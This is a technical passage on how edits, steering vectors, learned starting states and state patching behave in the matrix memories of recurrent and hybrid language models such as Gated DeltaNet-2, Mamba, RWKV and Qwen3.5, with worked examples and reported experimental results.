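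Two such writes in a row can move an edit to another address intact. With β = 2 and the keys (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which are 45° apart, the first write moves an edit at address (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and the second moves it to (0, 1). Each write reflects the address, so the two together rotate it by twice the angle between the keys. DeltaProduct, a relative of DeltaNet that applies several such writes per token, can perform this kind of rotation in one step.

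A researcher who checks only the original query would conclude that the model had erased the edit. Computing u′ from the recorded keys and write strengths gives the edit's new address. With β at most 1, later writes can also turn an address, but any turn also shortens it, as in the first example, where the address lost a fifth of its length.

### Erasing along a different direction

In DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA, the key k decides both which edits a write affects and in which direction it changes them. Several newer models separate these roles. All of them fit the form

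u′ = u − (pᵀu)m

where p determines whether the write affects the edit and m is the direction of the change.

| Model | p: an edit is safe if it is orthogonal to | m: the change lies along |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, KDA | k | βk |
| RWKV-7 | the removal key κ̂ | a ⊙ κ̂ |
| Kalman Delta Networks, diagonal version | k | k with each channel weighted by its uncertainty |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | b ⊙ k | k |
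| Erase-then-Delta | e, then k | γe, then βk |

The vector a holds a removal rate for each key channel, and b holds an erase gate for each. In Kalman Delta Networks, a later write does not remove an edit orthogonal to the write key. In RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet-2 it may, because RWKV-7's removal key κ̂ and Gated DeltaNet-2's gated key b ⊙ k can point in a different direction from the write key.

At every token, an Erase-then-Delta layer computes an erase address e with its own strength γ, clears part of what the memory returns at e, and then makes an ordinary delta write at k. An edit can therefore disappear without being replaced, even if no later token writes near it.

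*Erase-then-Delta Attention* reports that in trained language models, the absolute cosine between the erase direction e and the write key k averaged about 0.105, against roughly 0.07 for random directions in 128 dimensions. The layer had therefore learned to erase mostly away from the write key. The separate erase was strongest where decay was weakest. In heads that kept at least 90% of their content per token, it made up 69.1% of the total gate strength for removing old content, about three times the share of the delta correction. Gate strength measures how much the layer could remove rather than how much it did.

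In an Erase-then-Delta model, the slowly decaying heads have the strongest separate erasure, which weakens the earlier advice to place lasting edits in them. Erase-then-Delta was also worse than KDA at returning older values in another of the paper's tests, where the researchers read the memory with the original write keys.

Erasing at the learned addresses changed the current output fairly little. The researchers replayed the same gates with other erase directions and measured how much each erasure changed what the current token read from memory. The change averaged 6.4% for the learned addresses, 14.3% for random ones and 22.3% for the write key. The measure covers only what the current query reads, so it can't show whether the erased content would have mattered later.

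### Edits that grow

As long as p and m point the same way and β stays between 0 and 1, a write cannot lengthen an edit. Gated DeltaNet-2 loses this guarantee. Take k = (0.6, 0.8) and, for round numbers, the erase gates b = (1, 0), so that p = (0.6, 0). An edit at u = (0.8, −0.6) is orthogonal to k, and DeltaNet would leave it alone. Here pᵀu = 0.48 and the new address is

(0.8, −0.6) − 0.48 (0.6, 0.8) = (0.512, −0.984)

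The edit is now 11% longer, and the query k, which used to retrieve nothing from it, retrieves −0.48 d.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, derived the largest possible growth in one step. Let μ be the overlap of p with the unit key k, and γ the length of the part of p at right angles to k. Then the largest factor is

½ (√(μ² + γ²) + √((2 − μ)² + γ²))

It equals 1 only if γ = 0, which means that p and k are parallel. For gates between 0 and 1, γ² can't exceed μ(1 − μ), and substituting this limit gives a maximum of 2/√3, or about 1.155, at μ = 1/3. One token can therefore lengthen an edit by at most 15.5%, before decay shortens it.

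Sustained growth requires later tokens to stretch the memory in about the same direction as earlier ones. This happened when Zhang and colleagues trained Gated DeltaNet-2 on 64,000-token sequences, and 3 of 8 pretraining runs broke down numerically. When they replayed the sequence on which one run had failed, the memory overflowed at token 52,736. If the memory started at a size of about one, average growth of less than 0.2% per token would have been enough to make it overflow there.

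They then repeated the replay with every write after the first 64 tokens set to zero. This leaves the state at token 64 multiplied by all later transition matrices, exactly as an edit with the same content would be. The remaining state faded in Gated DeltaNet and KDA but kept growing in Gated DeltaNet-2.

Growth of this kind also destroys selectivity. In the failing run, nearly all of the state ended up along a single direction. Each old edit keeps its content d, but if the same few directions dominate every product of transition matrices, the addresses of different edits become almost parallel, and one query retrieves them all. The training loss showed little sign of the growth, and one run finished normally even though an entry of the state had reached 3 × 10³⁶. An ordinary edit added to an entry that large would be lost in rounding, so anyone editing the state should check its size first.

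Zhang and colleagues repaired the model by using √b ⊙ k for both p and m, which prevents growth without new writes. In fully recurrent models, this change raised the average retrieval score at 128,000 tokens from 4.82 to 11.62, while average accuracy on nine short tasks stayed at 50.39%.

RWKV-7's removal term has the same form with the two vectors swapped, which leaves the largest growth factor unchanged. By the formula, it could also lengthen an edit when decay is weak and removal rates differ across channels. Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

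### Changing a gate instead of the state

Separate gates also give researchers another place to intervene. With S̄ for the state after decay, Gated DeltaNet-2 makes the update

Sₜ = S̄ + (w ⊙ v − S̄(b ⊙ k))kᵀ

where w holds one write gate per value channel. Changing the erase gates by δb changes the new state by −S̄(δb ⊙ k)kᵀ, and changing the write gates by δw changes it by (δw ⊙ v)kᵀ. Both are ordinary edits with the address k, and they travel through later tokens like any other.

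The erase-gate term contains the stored memory, so changing an erase gate affects only what is already stored. At the start of a text, when the matrix is zero, the change has no effect. Later, the effect depends on which channel's gate is changed. Suppose the memory holds only the value x, under the key (1, 0), and the current key k is (0.6, 0.8). Raising the second erase gate by 0.5 does nothing, because the memory returns zero for (0, 0.4). Raising the first by 0.5 removes 0.3 x from the reading at k.

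The write-gate term does not contain the memory, so changing a write gate has an effect whether the memory is empty or full, except in channels where v is zero. This change can only strengthen or weaken the token's write. Storing something that v doesn't contain requires changing v or the matrix.

In Gated DeltaNet a single β controls both erasing and writing, and changing it by δβ changes the state by δβ(v − S̄k)kᵀ. When the memory is empty, β acts as a write gate. When the memory already returns v for k, changing β has no effect, so a researcher who tests β on a sentence that repeats a known fact could wrongly conclude that the head doesn't matter.

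Separate erase and write gates also let an editor protect an earlier edit from a later token whose key overlaps with it. Setting the erase gate b to zero at that token prevents the erasure, but the model still stores the token's value. The model behaves like linear attention for that token, so a later query at that key retrieves both the edit and the new value.

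## Steering by changing the state

Researchers usually steer a language model by adding a vector to its residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Every token has its own residual stream, so they have to add the vector again at each token. A matrix state carries over from one token to the next, so a single edit can influence all later tokens. However, the edit's strength changes as the model processes more tokens, and repeating the edit can make it far stronger than intended.

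### The dose of a repeated edit

Take a head with decay α and leave the delta rule aside. A single edit D has shrunk to αⁿD after n tokens. If the researcher instead adds D at each of n tokens, the state contains

D + αD + … + αⁿ⁻¹D = D(1 − αⁿ)/(1 − α)

which approaches D/(1 − α). A third method adds D only for the read. The head returns (S + D)q at each token, but the next update starts from S, so nothing builds up or fades. The table gives the resulting multiple of D for α = 0.99.

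| Where the researcher adds D | After 10 tokens | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the state, once | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| To the state, at every token | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| At the read only, at every token | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So a strength that works in ten-token test answers is about ten times too high for a long text. The model's own writes build up much less because they point in different directions. If they are unrelated and each has size one, their sum levels off at a size of about 7. A repeated edit as large as one write therefore ends up 14 times as large as that sum. An edit 7% as large as a write would eventually equal it.

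To hold the edit at exactly D, the researcher can add D once and then, at each later token, add back what the model has just removed, which is D(I − Mₜ). With plain decay at 0.99, that is 1% of D per token. This gives the same readings as adding D only at the read.

Delta-rule writes limit the build-up along keys that recur. If the edit has address u and every token writes at key u with β = 0.5, the limit falls from 100 times the edit's original size to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2 times. If only every twentieth token writes there and all other keys are orthogonal to u, the edit settles into a cycle between 16 and 31 times its original size. Random keys in 128 dimensions lower the limit only to 72 times on average.

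An edit whose address partly overlaps a recurring key k builds up in the part of the address orthogonal to k. For example, if the overlap is 0.6 and the model writes at k on every token, the accumulated address has a component of 1.2 along k and 80 orthogonal to it. A query at k then retrieves little of the edit, while a query in a direction the model seldom writes to may retrieve far too much.

Adding a vector to the residual stream also changes what later recurrent layers write to their states. If the vector changes every write in roughly the same way, those changes build up in the state.

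### State steering in Mamba and RWKV-5

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose introduced state steering in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) as a variant of a method for transformers. They used pairs of multiple-choice prompts in which one prompt ends with the answer letter that matches a behaviour and the other ends with the letter for the opposite answer. For each layer, they averaged the state at the answer letter over all matching prompts and subtracted the average over the others. They multiplied this difference by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and added the result to the layer's state.

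In RWKV-5, this difference is the average difference between the writes for the two final letters. The two prompts of a pair are identical up to the last letter, and the decay doesn't depend on the text, so everything the state held before that letter cancels. In Mamba, the decay depends on the text, so the two letters can also shrink the older content by different amounts.

The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5, both of which the researchers had fine-tuned for chat. RWKV-5 has matrix states, while this first version of Mamba has a state array with a separate decay for every entry. The published version of the paper, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), adds that each Mamba block has two state tensors, one for the convolution and one for the recurrence.

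The prompts covered seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Steering Mamba through the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, for survival instinct, and had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. State steering also changed behaviour in both models. Combining the two methods slightly increased the change, but for every behaviour the combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, where the responses were very irregular, adding state steering slightly reduced the effect.

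Paulo and colleagues suggest that activation steering already changes the state, so changing it further adds little. Steering does change the state in recurrent layers above the point where it is applied. But changes to a linear memory add up, so if steering has changed the state by E, an edit D still contributes Dq to the reading. Any loss of effect must arise elsewhere, for example in the normalisation after the read or in later layers.

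Measuring effects as changes in probability can also make the combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.80 and each kind of steering adds one unit to its log-odds. Either alone raises the probability to 0.92, a gain of 0.116. Both together raise it to 0.97, a gain of 0.167, which is less than the 0.232 obtained by adding the separate gains. The choice of layer may matter as well. For activation steering, Paulo and colleagues reported the largest effect across layers. If they did the same for the joint comparison, the combined effect would fall short of the sum whenever the two methods work best in different layers, even if their effects add exactly within each layer.

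A direct test would apply activation steering while resetting the states to their unsteered values at every token. If Paulo and colleagues are right, activation steering should then lose much of its effect, and adding state steering should contribute as much as it does alone.

They also steered free text by editing the state once, at the last token before the reply. When they asked RWKV-5 for a story about dogs and added the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English", multiplied by 0.5, the model wrote the story in French. Using the difference between writing about hate and writing about love made the dogs sullen and unfriendly. The size of the multiplier mattered in these examples. With the difference between the styles of a text message and a novel, the model wrote a short post about new earphones at a multiplier of 1, and only "U ok?" at 2.

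These are single examples without success rates. They also suit a one-time edit, because a text that begins in French tends to continue in French after the edit has faded.

### A word's direction in the state

Steering a model towards a concept requires a direction in the state that represents that concept. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, found such directions with a Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change to a layer's state changes the final layer's activations at the same and later tokens, and averaged these derivatives over 1,000 Wikipedia prompts. The averaged map converts a state into the coordinates from which the model predicts words, so it can show which words the state favours. The same map, used in reverse, gives a direction in the state for each word.

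In a matrix memory, the derivative of a single reading with respect to the state is an address-value pair whose address is the query. If the reading comes later, the query is carried back to the state being edited. A word's direction is an average of many such pairs, so it works best if the model reads the concept with similar queries in different contexts.

Wang and Reid tested Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Mamba-3 and Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers. Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 have matrix states; the versions that *Gated DeltaNet-2* used for comparison had 64 × 64 numbers per head. Mamba-3 rotates its state coordinates according to the token's position, so Wang and Reid aligned the coordinates before averaging.

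The lens often found concepts in the state that it missed in the residual stream. One prompt was about the country bordering the U.S. state where the Space Needle stands. In the state of one Mamba-2 layer, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, although the prompt never names the city. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border". The lens did not always find the relevant concept in the state. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never reached the state's top 100, yet the model answered correctly.

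To replace one concept with another, let x be the state written out as one long vector, and let a and b be the unit directions of the old and the new concept. The simplest edit is

x + (xᵀa)(b − a)

The edit moves the state's component along a to b. If xᵀa is negative, however, it pushes the state away from the new concept. Wang and Reid therefore use the absolute value, |xᵀa|(b − a), and call the method sign-guarded steering. They compare it with an exchange, which swaps the state's components along a and b.

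They applied these edits at every token of the prompt in the middle half of the layers, and the state carried each edit forward. The sign of xᵀa therefore affects the size of later edits as well as their direction. Let c be the overlap aᵀb. If xᵀa is positive, an edit multiplies it by c, so the next edit is smaller. If xᵀa is negative, the guarded edit multiplies it by 2 − c, so the next edit is larger. With c = 0.95 and a decay of 0.99 throughout the layer, the edits in the negative case grow by about 4% per token, or sevenfold over 50 tokens, unless new writes interfere.

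The method's success is probably due in part to the size of the edits. On Mamba-2, guarded state edits brought the target word into the model's top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials. When each edit was held to a relative size of about 0.026%, the number fell to 49, although the target's rank still improved in 332 trials. Direction also matters, since neither reversing the guarded edits nor using random directions produced any successes.

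Repetition may also explain why the exchange rarely worked in the state, succeeding in 31 of 446 trials on Mamba-1, 1 of 335 on Mamba-2, 7 of 728 on Mamba-3 and none of 621 on Nemotron. Exchanging twice restores the original, so in a slowly decaying state the exchange at one token largely undoes the previous one.

### Naming a concept and reasoning from it

In the naming task, the prompt asks for something such as a country, and the edit replaces the model's answer with another country. The reasoning task uses questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, if the edit changes that step from Brazil to Mexico, the model should answer a question about the country's language with "Spanish". The table gives the results of sign-guarded steering.

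| Model | Naming: state only | Naming: residual only | Naming: both | Reasoning (of 90): state only | Reasoning: residual only | Reasoning: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 65% | 93% | 96% | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Mamba-2 | 77% | 87% | 99% | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Mamba-3 | 91% | 98% | 93% | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 79% | 97% | 100% | 5 | 16 | 1 |

All four models named the new concept far more often than they reasoned from it. With both edits, they gave the concept itself as the answer in 37 to 74 of the 90 reasoning trials. For example, when asked for Einstein's first name after an edit to Newton, they answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac". This fits how Wang and Reid built the directions. Each direction is the change that makes the model more likely to produce a particular word, so a strong push along it can make the model produce that word whatever the question asks.

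Editing only the state of Mamba-3 gave the best reasoning result, with 16 successes. One of these met the criterion even without an edit, so 15 were new. Random edits of the same size produced no more successes than the unedited model. When Wang and Reid also edited the residual stream, the model named the new concept instead of answering the question in 11 of the 16 cases. In one trial, the edit changed an elephant to a snake, which made "tongue" the correct answer. The model produced "tongue" after the state edit alone, but "snake" after the joint edit.

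The low numbers partly reflect the models' limited ability. Without any edit, they answered only 20 to 49 of the 90 original questions correctly, and nobody checked whether they knew the answers for the new concepts.

These experiments also give evidence on whether the effects of state and activation steering add up. With the simple unguarded edit on Mamba-3, the reasoning task had 3 successes with the residual edit, 12 with the state edit and 14 with both. One success needed no edit, so the gains were 2, 11 and 13, and the joint gain equals the sum of the separate ones. In a related task, where the model had to apply functions such as "capital of" to the edited concept, the residual edit gained 10 successes out of 192, the state edit 8 and both together 22, which is more than the sum. State steering is therefore not generally redundant when combined with residual-stream steering. Paulo and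 colleagues' explanation also doesn't fit the guarded edits on Mamba-3. There, adding the residual edit removed every success of the state edit, whereas a redundant edit would have left them in place.

In another test, Wang and Reid added a word's direction to the state while the model processed a question about injected thoughts. They supplied the start of the answer, which said there was an injected thought and stopped just before naming it. The injected word was the most likely next word in 93 of 99 trials for Nemotron, 49 of 101 for Mamba-3, 4 of 99 for Mamba-2 and none for Mamba-1. Adding the word to the residual stream worked in at most 6 trials per model. Because the supplied text already said there was an injected thought, the test shows only that the injected word can reach the output.

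In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) devised a test of whether a transformer reasons from an edited concept. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a series of moves and write down each intermediate state. They then changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, against about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, which would not happen if the edit simply pushed the model towards one answer.

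By contrast, the ordinary steering vectors that worked in the two tasks Shih and colleagues examined were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical difference between the model's activations with and without the task. Vectors the size of that difference had little effect. Shih and colleagues chose both tasks because steering was strong in them, so the result may not hold for steering in general.

The same test works on a matrix state. After replacing Brazil with Mexico, the researcher asks for the language, the capital and the currency in separate runs from the edited state. If all three answers change to the Mexican ones, the model is using the new concept. If it answers "Mexico" each time, the edit has only made that word more likely.

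### Learned starting states

A model normally starts a text with its matrices at zero. A researcher can train these starting matrices on examples, rather than choose an edit by hand, and leave all the weights unchanged. In *S0 Tuning*, Young (2026) did this with the 768 matrices of Qwen3.5-4B, which hold 12.6 million numbers. The training data were about 48 correct solutions that the model had generated for HumanEval programming problems. On 84 other HumanEval problems, the model's score rose from 48.8% to 72.2%, averaged over ten training runs.

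LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weight matrices, reached 61.5%. The comparison favours the starting states, because LoRA changed only the eight attention layers of Qwen3.5. On FalconH1-7B, which combines Mamba-2 with attention, LoRA also changed the input weights of the recurrent layers, and the two methods scored about the same, at 71.4% and 71.8%. When LoRA on Qwen had more trainable parameters, as many as the starting states have, it lowered the score by 15.5 points on average.

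The gain increased with the size of the Qwen3.5 model, from 2.6 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 19.0 at 2 billion, 23.6 at 4 billion and 44.0 at 9 billion. Part of the 9-billion-parameter model's gain was recovered performance, because Young had switched off the models' reasoning before the answer, which hurt the largest model most. The trained states also improved Qwen3.5-4B by 4.8 and 2.8 points on two mathematics tests but did not improve scores on a test of writing database queries.

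The right scaling factor for the starting state differed between models. Young used 0.07 for Qwen3.5 and 0.65 for FalconH1. At 0.07, FalconH1 gained only 8.3 points, and at 2.0 it did worse than without any starting state.

How long a starting state matters depends on the head. After T tokens, the remaining contribution of S₀ is S₀M₁ ⋯ M_T. After a 200-token prompt, about 0.2% of it remains in a head with a half-life of 22 tokens, and 93% in a head with a half-life of 2,000 tokens. Training probably favours the slow heads, because the gradient from the answer back to S₀ passes through the same product.

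Young reports that the direct influence of the starting state on the output, measured as a ratio of KL divergences, had fallen to 0.03% by the end of the prompt. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the model's scores, so a ratio of 0.03% would mean that about 1.7% of the original change remained. Small changes can still decide between two nearly equal options. Among 27 problems that the model solved only with the trained state, 23 of the new solutions differed from the old ones in the first character.

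Young argues that the recurrence amplifies the starting state into a different solution. But a Gated DeltaNet layer cannot amplify an edit while the text stays the same, so the amplification more likely comes from the difference in the first character.

### Offsets that do not fade

In *State-offset Tuning*, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) avoid the fading by training an offset D that the model adds to the state only when reading from it. What the model reads from D still depends on the query, but D never enters the recurrence. They also tried a simpler version that adds the same trained vector to every output, whatever the query. The table shows results for Mamba-1 models on Spider, a test of writing database queries, and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

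| Method | Share of numbers trained (1.4-billion model) | Spider (1.4 billion) | GLUE (130 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 12.81% | 39.7 | 68.6 |
| Starting state | 0.23% | 51.8 | 77.4 |
| Offset selected by the query | 0.23% | 57.4 | 78.5 |
| Same offset for every query | 0.01% | 53.0 | 77.7 |
| LoRA | 0.46% | 56.3 | 78.3 |

Prefix tuning trains artificial tokens that precede the text. Kang and colleagues point out that in a state space model with fixed coefficients, these tokens can only change the state the real text starts from, so training that state directly can do at least as much. A prefix is even more limited in a matrix memory with one write per token, because 30 artificial tokens can store at most 30 key-value pairs in each matrix.

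The offset outperforms the starting state by a fairly large margin on Spider, which fits the prediction that a constant dose works better than a fading one. Kang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the differences of about one point on GLUE mean little. Young found a smaller advantage on Qwen3.5-4B, where a per-token offset raised the HumanEval score by 27.1 points and the starting state raised it by 23.5 in the same set of runs. The offset requires extra computation at every token, whereas the starting state adds none once the text has begun.

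### Mixing states

A researcher can also mix the states from two texts or two training runs. Because the read is linear, querying λS_A + (1 − λ)S_B returns the same mixture of the two separate readings. If state A stores a value at an address that B leaves empty, an equal mixture returns that value at half strength. If A and B store different values at the same address, it returns their average, which may not correspond to either.

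Normalisation after the read restores some of the strength lost in averaging. When the two readings are unrelated and equally large, each keeps about 71% of its size in the normalised average. Adding the states instead of averaging them gives a reading in the same direction, so the normalised output is the same at first. The outputs diverge as the text continues, because the model's new writes enter at full strength in both cases and outweigh the averaged state sooner than the larger summed state.

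Suppose the states of two runs are mixed to start a third, and all three runs then read the same further text. In the lowest recurrent layer, the third run's state remains exactly the mixture of the other two, provided that no attention layer lies below that layer and its convolution cache matches. States in higher layers can drift from the mixture, as they did when Liu and colleagues combined states from separate chunks of text.

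Training a starting state fits the states of all its layers to each other. Averaging, layer by layer, two starting states that were trained for different tasks doesn't preserve that fit. Before relying on such a mixture, a researcher should compare it with each state alone at half strength, because if half strength is enough for a task, any mixture would look successful.

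## Swapping and removing whole states to find what they do

Steering experiments show that changing a state can change the output. To find out what a model normally keeps in its states, researchers patch or delete whole states and check which parts of the answer change.

Patching a matrix state copies over everything its head has stored from the text. A patch in an attention layer is more precise because a researcher can copy the key and value of a single token, although in higher layers these also reflect earlier tokens.

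A state patch transfers fewer differences when the two prompts differ in only one word. Take the earlier pair "Anna lives in Rome" and "Anna lives in Oslo", each now followed by the same sentence. In the lowest recurrent layer, most of what the runs stored before the city cancels in the difference S′ − S, as it did in the differences used for steering. The rest comes mainly from the writes for the city and, because of the short convolution, for the next three tokens. In higher layers, every write after the city can differ.

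A patch limited to one key k would copy only (S′ − S)kkᵀ. A second patch can copy the rest of the difference, (S′ − S)(I − kkᵀ). If the first patch changes the answer from Rome to Oslo and the second does not, the model reads the city from address k. If only the second patch changes the answer, the researcher has probably chosen the wrong address. A whole-state patch is the sum of the two, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

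In *WriteSAE*, Young replaced single writes in Qwen3.5, which is close to patching one key, but the replacements were pairs from the trained dictionary rather than content from another run. The tests on trained language models described below copy or delete whole matrices.

### Keeping one memory or crossing two

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues separated the two memories of hybrid models in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They let a model read a context, saved its attention cache and its recurrent states (including the convolution caches), and then gave it a question with both memories or only one. All layers processed the question normally, so the test concerns only what the model carried over from the context.

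In one task, the context was a dictionary of 15 to 30 short entries, and the question asked for one of the values. In another, the context was an instruction to answer only in a particular language, and the question that followed was in English.

They also had the model answer using the attention cache from one context and the recurrent states from another. Each context contained a dictionary and a language instruction, but the two had different values for the same key and different languages. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that had the value from the context that supplied the attention cache and the language from the context that supplied the recurrent states.

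| Model | Lookup: attention only | Lookup: recurrent only | Language: attention only | Language: recurrent only | Crossed: both as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 0% | 1% | 70% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 0% | 8% | 83% | 95–96% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 64% | 0% | 1% | 79% | 99% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 0% | 5% | 61% | 87–89% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 85% | 0% | 25% | 41% | 71–72% |
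| Kimi Linear | 94% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 98–100% |
| OLMo Hybrid | 99% | 0% | 1% | 72% | 94–96% |

With both memories, all these models scored at least 99% on lookup and 92% on language. The separation is nearly perfect in the two main test models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. It weakens in larger versions of Falcon-H1, which follow the language instruction less well from the recurrent states and somewhat better from the attention cache. Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba side by side in every layer, and the larger versions may have learned to divide the work between them differently.

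Lookup from the recurrent states failed even with very short dictionaries, so the limited size of the matrices doesn't explain the failure. Since purely recurrent models can do some recall on similar tasks, hybrids have probably learned to use attention for lookup instead.

The language result is odder, because the attention cache still contains the instruction. With only the attention cache, Qwen3.5-9B answered ordinary questions in English, but when Afendulev and colleagues asked which language it had to use, it gave that language's English name in 90% of cases. With only the recurrent states, it gave the name in the required language in 95% of cases. A model that is already answering in French can easily produce "Français" without looking up the instruction. The test had only one prompt for each of 20 languages, and Falcon-H1-3B did not show the same pattern.

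Results for personas, such as a pirate or a wizard, were less consistent. Qwen3.5-4B stayed in character in 49% of answers with the recurrent states alone, 14% with the attention cache alone, and 69% with both. In the two larger Falcon-H1 models, the attention cache was better than the recurrent states at keeping the model in character.

Afendulev and colleagues caution that deleting one memory creates an unnatural condition. A model normally updates both memories at every token, so a mismatch between them could cause some of the failures. That is unlikely to explain the main result, because both memories in the crossing test come from real texts and the small models combined them without trouble. However, crossing only shows which memory the answer follows when the two disagree. The recurrent states may still contain the dictionary value in a form that the rest of the model doesn't use.

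### False recall from the recurrent states

Afendulev and colleagues also tested whether the recurrent states keep individual words. They gave the models lists of related words, such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and asked whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list. The table shows how often the models answered "yes" using only their recurrent states.

| Model | Related word, not in the list | Unrelated word, not in the list | Word in the list |
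|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 48% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 100% |

With both memories, none of the models accepted an absent word. The recurrent states evidently preserve the topic of a list much better than its exact words. Most models accepted a listed word more often than a related word that was missing, but this doesn't require a record of the word, because adding "sleep" to a list about sleep also strengthens the topic.

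A second test used lists that contained, for example, "sunflower" and "moonlight", and asked whether "sunlight" was in the list. With only the recurrent states, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes in 32% of cases. The rate was 18% when the list contained only the first part of the word, 5% when it contained only the second, and 10% for unrelated words. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the states keep the parts of words but not which parts belong together. The results for Qwen3.5-27B don't fit this conclusion well, because it answered yes in 52% of cases when both parts were present and in 50% and 52% when only one was.

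### Deleting states

Yu and colleagues tested lookup in two larger hybrids, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear. They hid an item at one of five depths in a long text, with 100 texts per depth. They then saved the model's memory of the text and set parts of it to zero before the model continued. Zeroing the attention caches reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% in both models. Zeroing all the recurrent states left accuracy at 99% in Qwen3-Next and 100% in Kimi Linear.

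This was an easy test, and Yu and colleagues say it doesn't show that the states are redundant in general. On 13 harder long-context tasks, they zeroed only the heads and channels with half-lives below about 100 tokens. Kimi Linear's average score still fell by 4 points on texts of 4,000 tokens and 7 points on texts of 16,000. The losses were largest in tasks with several keys or values, frequent words, or questions about a passage. Qwen3-Next's average changed by at most one point, but its score on one of the tasks with several keys fell from 100% to 87%.

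Recurrent states seem to matter much more for continuing ordinary text. In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B on 4,096 tokens of a book and transferred its memory to Qwen3.5-9B, which then predicted the next 64 tokens without processing the earlier ones itself. The two models' recurrent states have the same shape, so Villani could copy them directly, but the attention cache needed a fitted conversion. The table gives the average prediction loss over 64 books.

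| Memory given to Qwen3.5-9B | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| None | 3.25 |
| Converted attention cache | 3.12 |
| Converted attention cache and copied recurrent states | 2.29 |
| Complete converted memory from a different book | 3.32 |
| Its own memory after reading the book | 2.16 |

The attention cache alone recovered only 12% of the benefit of having read the book, while both memories together recovered 88%. The recurrent states may carry useful information about the book, or the model may perform badly with a full attention cache and empty recurrent states, a combination that never occurs in training. Villani's test with memory from a different book doesn't separate these explanations, because it replaced the attention cache along with the states. A better comparison would combine the right attention cache with recurrent states from another book. If the loss stayed near 3.12, the extra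 benefit would come from the states' content.

### States that have already read the question

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) redirected lookup by copying recurrent states, which at first seems to contradict the lookup results. Each prompt contained a dictionary of eight entries, a question about one key, and the beginning of the answer, up to just before the value. They paired prompts that had the same dictionary and length but asked about different keys.

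Zeng and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on both prompts up to the next-to-last token. They then copied the states of layers 16 to 18, the three recurrent layers just below attention layer 19, from one run to the other and let the model process the final token. In 99% of cases, the model returned the value the other prompt asked for. Copying the states of either of two other groups of recurrent layers never had this effect, and neither did replacing the input to layers 16 to 18 at the final token.

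These states had already processed the question. The beginning of the answer also repeated the key, as in "The value of mango is", so the three layers had to carry its identity over only a token or two. Zeng and colleagues found that the attention layer uses the three layers' output to form its query. They measured the attention layer's preference for the right entry as a difference in log attention. Removing the three layers' contribution from the query lowered this preference from 5.45 to 1.36, while removing it from the dictionary keys instead left the preference at 4.80.

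This resolves the apparent conflict. Afendulev and colleagues removed what the recurrent layers had stored from the context, then let those layers read the question. Yu and colleagues also let the layers process whatever followed the stored text. Lookup in these hybrids therefore depends on what the recurrent layers compute from the question, and hardly at all on what they stored from the dictionary. Deleting the states just before the final token should then harm lookup much more than deleting them before the question, at least in small models.

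In large models, other layers can compensate for those removed. When Zeng and colleagues removed the output of layers 16 to 18 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers found the value and the model still answered every question correctly. Removing the corresponding layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B reduced accuracy to 13%. A researcher who only tried removal on the 9B model would have overlooked layers that can redirect almost every answer.

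Removing a layer's output is also different from removing its memory. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell to 5% without the output of its first recurrent layer. But accuracy was back at 100% when Zeng and colleagues replaced the recurrent part of the first three layers with a fixed linear map that processes each token separately. Those layers didn't need memory for this task, but they did for general text, where the replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

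These prompt pairs would suit a one-key patch, because the two runs differ only in the key they ask about. But a patch in a single head could easily fail. In Qwen3.5-9B, copying the outputs of all three layers changed the answer in 99% of cases, but copying only one never did. In Qwen3.5-27B, redirecting 98% of answers required copying the outputs of five groups of layers together. A fair test would need to copy the matching address in many heads at once.

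### Recall in models without attention

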